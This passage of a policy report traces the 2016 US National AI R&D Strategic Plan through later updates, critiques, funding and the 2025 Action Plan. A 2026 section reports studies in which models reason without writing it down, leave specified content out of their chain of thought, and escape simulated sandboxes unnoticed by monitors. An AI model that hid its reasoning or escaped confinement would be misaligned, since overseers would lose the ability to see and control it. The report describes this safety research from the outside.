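Russell and colleagues gave long-term research about as much space as short-term research. They compared it to home insurance, a modest investment that makes sense even if the house probably won't burn down. By that standard, the task force did very little. It gave no examples or experiments, and it didn't separate problems that engineers could start on immediately, such as confinement, from a problem with a known mathematical obstacle.

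Most experts cited in 2016, though, thought general AI was decades away. A panel convened in 2008 and 2009 by AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, was skeptical of an "intelligence explosion" but still recommended research on the subject. The companion report, as quoted by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, advised policymakers to prepare for speculative risks by tackling "the less extreme risks already seen today" while also investing in longer-term research. In an interview quoted in Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI*, President Obama said most people were worrying about their jobs, not about the singularity, the idea of runaway machine intelligence.

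Given those views, the mention of recursive self-improvement in a White House research plan is notable, especially because so many agencies had to agree on the plan. Researchers could then cite an official document when they applied for funding.

The argument for starting with present risks supports most of the research in the passage, since better monitoring and confinement also help with ordinary systems. But it gives little support to research on value frameworks that resist self-modification, because no system in use in 2016 needed them. For the government to fund that research, someone had to request it specifically, and the plan did so only weakly, in one clause.

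### Explainability in 2026

Many language models now write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. People can check this text, but it is not quite the built-in explanation that the task force wanted, because a model can reach an answer by steps it doesn't write down. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

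Developers now typically use one leading AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This is close to the Etzionis' design, and its main difficulty is getting worse. The technical report behind AISI's post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

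A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

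AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted environments like the ones the task force wanted for confinement. The monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI was testing a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off.

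OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the trend will continue. The researchers found that models that predict text better after their initial training can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Further training by reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. The researchers called these measures imperfect but expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. People can now read far more of a system's reasoning than they could in 2016, but they have less and less assurance that they are seeing all the reasoning that matters.

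### AI that speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement has also become a practical research subject. After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that the team examined internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

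The estimate depends on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times the earlier pace when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders also can't check the whole case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers.

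This only partly matches what the task force described, which was software that modifies itself in place of human programmers. Anthropic's staff use AI to help build the next model. People can still examine each new model before using it, though the decline in monitorability makes that harder.

Faster research also doesn't have to lead to runaway improvement. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, described a loop in which better models do more research, which produces better models. If a gain of 10 points leads to one of 8, then 6.4, and so on, each a fifth smaller than the last, the gains add up to 50 points. If each gain were larger than the one before, progress would keep accelerating. Davidson thought METR's findings made an intelligence explosion somewhat more likely but far from inevitable, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow the loop later.

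Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

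## What happened to the plan after 2016?

The 2016 plan set no budgets, no research agenda for any single agency and no policy on the use of AI. An agency such as NSF negotiates its budget request with the Office of Management and Budget, and Congress then decides how much money the agency gets. The task force had no say at either stage, and NSF could have ignored the plan's safety strategy without breaking any rule.

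Computing researchers reacted warmly at first and asked for few changes. *Thoughts from White House Frontier's Conference and the National AI R&D Strategic* (Wright, Hager and Mynatt, 2016) summarized the plan for the Computing Community Consortium within a week of its release. It listed the seven strategies and two closing recommendations and proposed no changes. Mynatt, the consortium's chair, was impressed by the scientific visions at the White House conference, which was praise more for the speakers than for the plan.

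More detailed criticism came in 2018, after NITRD asked the public whether and how to revise the plan. Douglas (2018) passed the request on to computing researchers in *NITRD Request for Information on the AI Strategic Plan*, and they had until 26 October to reply. NITRD received nearly 50 responses.

### What the critics wanted

MITRE (2018), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, thought the plan was technically accurate and wanted to keep all seven strategies. It objected to the statement that agencies would continue to pursue their own priorities while coordinating. In MITRE's view, this left the NSTC to follow, analyze and report on research that it should have been driving. An executive order makes advising OMB on agencies' research budgets one of the council's functions, so the council had more influence than the plan used.

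MITRE wanted the White House to turn the strategies into specific outcomes and name a lead agency for each. A White House committee would track progress, and OSTP and OMB would check whether agencies' budget requests supported the plan. For example, one outcome for Strategy 4 might have been a tested method for verifying a robot that keeps learning after release, with NSF in the lead and NASA in support. OMB could then have questioned an NSF budget request that included no money for that work.

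There are reasonable arguments for the weaker version, but most of MITRE's proposal withstands them because it relied on the influence the White House already has over budget requests. Agencies answer to Congress for their missions and appropriations, and an interagency committee can't order the National Institutes of Health to move money from cancer to robotics. The plan also needed support from agencies with very different jobs, which might have refused binding targets. Basic research is also hard to manage by outcomes, since nobody in 2016 knew which approach to verification would work. An agency can fairly refuse to promise a result by a certain date, but it can still report how much it spent on the research.

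The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, was more concerned about the amount of funding. In its *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018), director Daniel Castro accepted that the plan was not a budget proposal but wanted it used to press Congress on underfunding. NSF was spending $122 million a year on core AI research. In 2017 it also received $174 million in AI proposals that it rated competitive or highly competitive but couldn't fund. Funding those as well would have brought the total to about $296 million, nearly two and a half times what it was spending.

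That is better evidence of a shortfall than the task force offered, because it concerns AI specifically and counts actual projects. It doesn't show that AI was worse off than other sciences, though, since NSF turns down good proposals in every field.

Castro also disagreed with the plan's goal of fairness, transparency and accountability "by design", which he thought put the burden on the wrong people. Suppose a developer sells a hiring program that treats applicants fairly in tests, and a company that buys it retrains it on the company's own biased hiring records. The developer can't prevent the harm, but the company could catch it by analyzing the program's errors. Castro wanted research on methods that help the operator, whoever puts a system to use, verify its behavior and correct harmful results. This works when the operator has enough information. But a company that buys a finished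 model may know little about how the developer trained it, so research on design is still necessary.

AAAI (2018) asked for the most on safety. It wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering, which would learn from how engineers make other machines safe. AAAI considered losing control of an AI system no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. It was particularly worried about speed and scale. Trading programs already made decisions faster than people could monitor them, and AAAI suggested that the government consider limits in some settings.

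In the same response, AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were skeptical about "superintelligent AI" and that false perceptions of threat should not hold back research. Its case for safety research therefore had little to do with the plan's two sentences on self-improving systems. The comparison with other machines works well when failures are accidents, but less well when a system can look for a way around its monitor.

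AAAI also wanted longer-term funding for work that combines AI with psychology and the social sciences. NSF had run effective programs of this kind, but each lasted only a few years. A professor who spends years building a joint team needs to expect that grants will still be available when it is ready.

### The two recommendations

The plan's first recommendation was that agencies develop an implementation framework to identify research opportunities and coordinate their investments. The task force suggested a NITRD working group on AI as one way to do this. In the 2019 update to the plan, the National Science and Technology Council reported that it had set up a framework with three parts:

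- The Select Committee on AI, made up of the heads of the main research agencies, advises the White House on priorities. The White House announced it in May 2018.
- The Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI, which dates from 2016, carries out the committee's instructions and maintains the plan.
- The AI R&D Interagency Working Group, under NITRD, brings together program managers and technical experts. It also reports what the government spends on AI research.

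This is the best documented effect of the plan, because the council said the framework was a way to implement the 2016 recommendation. The working group closely matches what the task force had suggested. It helps agencies coordinate, but it doesn't control their money.

The second recommendation was to study how to create and sustain a healthy AI research workforce. In its introduction to the 2019 update, the council described the new coordinating bodies in detail but did not mention such a study. It simply said that skilled AI researchers were scarce and in high demand.

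Castro had already described part of the problem. He reported that 58 percent of new computer science PhDs took private-sector jobs in 2015, up from 38 percent in 2005. In 2014, the median salary for a postdoctoral researcher was $55,000 at a university and $110,000 in industry. He proposed awards for young AI researchers who agreed to stay in academia for a fixed period. A national study might have shown how large the awards needed to be.

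### Parker at OSTP and the 2019 update

By December 2018 Parker was OSTP's assistant director for AI and was helping to revise the plan she had co-chaired. Federal News Network reported that she told an audience in Washington the Trump administration was "very pleased with the gist" of the plan. She said that most of the public comments were positive and that the plan needed more emphasis in some areas, not an overhaul. Since companies were now investing heavily, she wanted federal money to go to challenges "not going to be solved by the open market", which was also the plan's economic argument.

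She also spoke about two of the problems in Strategy 4: AI systems could give answers that people didn't understand, and attackers could poison their data or trick them, for instance into identifying a turtle as a rifle. She did not discuss self-improving AI or value alignment in the reported remarks.

According to Nextgov's *White House plans spring release of AI research strategy*, Parker also promised a process for tracking federal investments, because stating a plan is different from showing progress on it. MITRE had made much the same point less than six weeks earlier.

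The update came out in June 2019. The council kept all seven strategies, since nobody had asked to remove any, and reprinted their 2016 text with only minor edits to the general introduction. It put new material in shaded boxes above the old text of each strategy. Many respondents had wanted the government to work more closely with companies, so the council added an eighth strategy on public-private partnerships. MITRE, which had also pushed for this, estimated that the government was spending just over $1.5 billion a year on AI research, while venture capitalists had invested about $6 billion in US AI in 2017.

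The council did not adopt MITRE's stronger proposals. In the update's cover letter, Michael Kratsios, then deputy assistant to the president for technology policy, repeated that the plan did not define research agendas for individual agencies. Castro (2019) nevertheless welcomed the update in *Updated R&D Strategic Plan Strengthens Federal Commitment to AI*.

President Donald Trump put more direct pressure on budgets in February 2019, when he signed an executive order directing the heads of research agencies to consider AI a priority and to take this into account in their budget proposals. The word "consider" made the instruction weak, and the order left room for each agency's mission, but an agency head has more reason to follow a presidential order than a research plan.

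Congress then put some of the coordination into law. The National AI Initiative Act, which took effect in January 2021, made OSTP responsible for coordinating federal AI efforts and directed NSF to fund AI research and education. It also requires an annual report to Congress that includes agencies' AI research budgets. Parker became the first director of the National AI Initiative Office, which the White House set up to coordinate this work.

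### How the safety wording changed

The 2019 update kept the two sentences on long-term safety and value alignment unchanged, because the council reprinted the original text of Strategy 4. In the accompanying box, the council called for "robust and trustworthy AI systems". Respondents had asked for more attention to trustworthiness, by which they meant fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency.

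The summary of the strategy changed more. In 2016 it began with the condition that people must have assurance of a system's safety and security before its use becomes common. In 2019 the council replaced this with a research topic, asking agencies to "advance knowledge of how to design" systems that are reliable, dependable, safe and trustworthy. The original condition is still in the body of the update, but someone who reads only the summary will miss it.

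The summary of Strategy 3 also became narrower. In 2016 the task force wanted research on both the ethical, legal and social implications of AI and methods for designing better systems. The 2019 summary covers only systems that incorporate such concerns "through technical mechanisms". A study of how automated hiring affects a town's job market would fit the 2016 summary but probably not the 2019 one. The strategy's title still includes understanding the implications, so an agency could still have funded the study.

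The council also called general-purpose AI a long-term research goal and wanted methods to ensure that AI's effects are "robustly positive into the future". It assigned the development of these methods to three strategies, which makes it hard to say who should work on them.

### Which programs did the plan cause?

NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* lists federal AI research by strategy and then by sector, and describes it as progress on the national plan. But any AI project can fit under one of eight broad strategies, even if the agency never consulted the plan. NITRD emphasized that agencies invest from their own "unique mission perspectives". To credit the plan with a project, one would need to know that the agency would have acted differently without the plan.

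Three programs from those years supported research on safety or ethics, and for none of them is there good evidence of this:

| Program | Agency | Money | Connection to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart and Autonomous Systems, which asked for "ethical" machines among other things | NSF, with Parker's division | $16.5 million expected | NSF described the program in its 2017 budget request, before the task force existed |
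| XAI, on explaining the decisions of AI systems | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | $75 million committed in 2017 | Matches Strategy 4, but DARPA had its own reasons to want explanations |
| AI Next, which covers robustness, security and explainability along with new AI methods | DARPA | $2 billion over several years, announced in 2018 | The 2019 update lists it under Strategy 1 |

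DARPA counted existing programs in the $2 billion for AI Next, and only part of the money was for safety. DARPA had a member on the task force, so where the plan matches DARPA's programs, it may be describing what DARPA already intended to do.

Total spending doesn't clearly show whether the plan influenced agencies either. According to a May 2018 White House fact sheet, federal spending on AI research had grown by more than 40 percent since 2015. But companies also increased their investment in those years, and China published a national AI plan in 2017. Either could have led an agency to spend more on AI without the 2016 plan.

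### The rewrite that has not appeared

The Biden administration updated the plan again in 2023 and added a ninth strategy, on international collaboration. Parker, who had left the White House by then, returned to OSTP in January 2025, at the start of Trump's second term. She had left again by October, when a biography listed her as a former White House official.

NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published on 29 April, asked how the government could rewrite the 2023 update to make the United States the "unrivaled world leader" in AI. The new plan would focus on the federal government's "unique role" in research over the next three to five years, so it kept the task force's idea of doing what companies won't do. Its stated aims were faster innovation, economic and national security, human flourishing and continued US dominance,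 and did not include safety.

Comments closed on 29 May. In July the White House released the much broader *2025 AI Action Plan*, which recommended publishing a new R&D plan under OSTP's leadership. The Action Plan also covers subjects the 2016 plan left out, such as government purchasing, data center permits and export controls.

The Action Plan gives more attention to safety research than the request for comments did. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the plan advises NSF, DARPA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to prioritize research on how AI systems work (interpretability), how to keep them under human control, and how to make them robust against attack. Strategy 4 also covered explainability, loss of control and security, but the Action Plan names the agencies that should do the work, which is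 part of what MITRE had wanted in 2018.

Naming agencies makes it easier to check on them. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviewed all 103 of the Action Plan's recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had produced a finished public output for seven, partly implemented 54 and was still working on nine. The other 33 could not be verified. Most of the evidence of progress was paperwork, such as guidance, requests for information and calls for proposals, and agencies did best on recommendations they could meet by publishing a document. MITRE's system would probably have had the same weakness, since an agency can announce a verification program much sooner than it can produce a reliable method.

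A new R&D plan had apparently not appeared by late 2026. As of June, the latest entry about it on NITRD's news page was the public comments, posted a year earlier. That is weak evidence by itself, because the page also omitted a budget report that NITRD had published in May, but the Wilson Center did not mention a new plan either.

In August, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP still owed an AI plan, referring to the AI strategy promised in the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) rather than a new R&D plan. The national security strategy covers AI mainly as one of several technologies for military advantage and homeland defense. It leaves research budget priorities for fiscal year 2028 to a separate memorandum, so OSTP can guide agencies' spending without a new R&D plan.

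Much of the 2016 structure has survived in the budget. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) reports a request of $2.8 billion for AI research in fiscal year 2026, about two and a half times what the government spent in 2015. The amounts aren't strictly comparable, since the earlier one is actual unclassified spending. NITRD's summary of the research covers basic methods, collaboration between people and AI, security and resilience, datasets, and standards, which correspond to Strategies 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. NITRD has a separate category for the workforce. The summary doesn't mention the ethical, legal and societal research of Strategy 3, and it refers to "security and resilience" where the 2016 plan had "safety and security".
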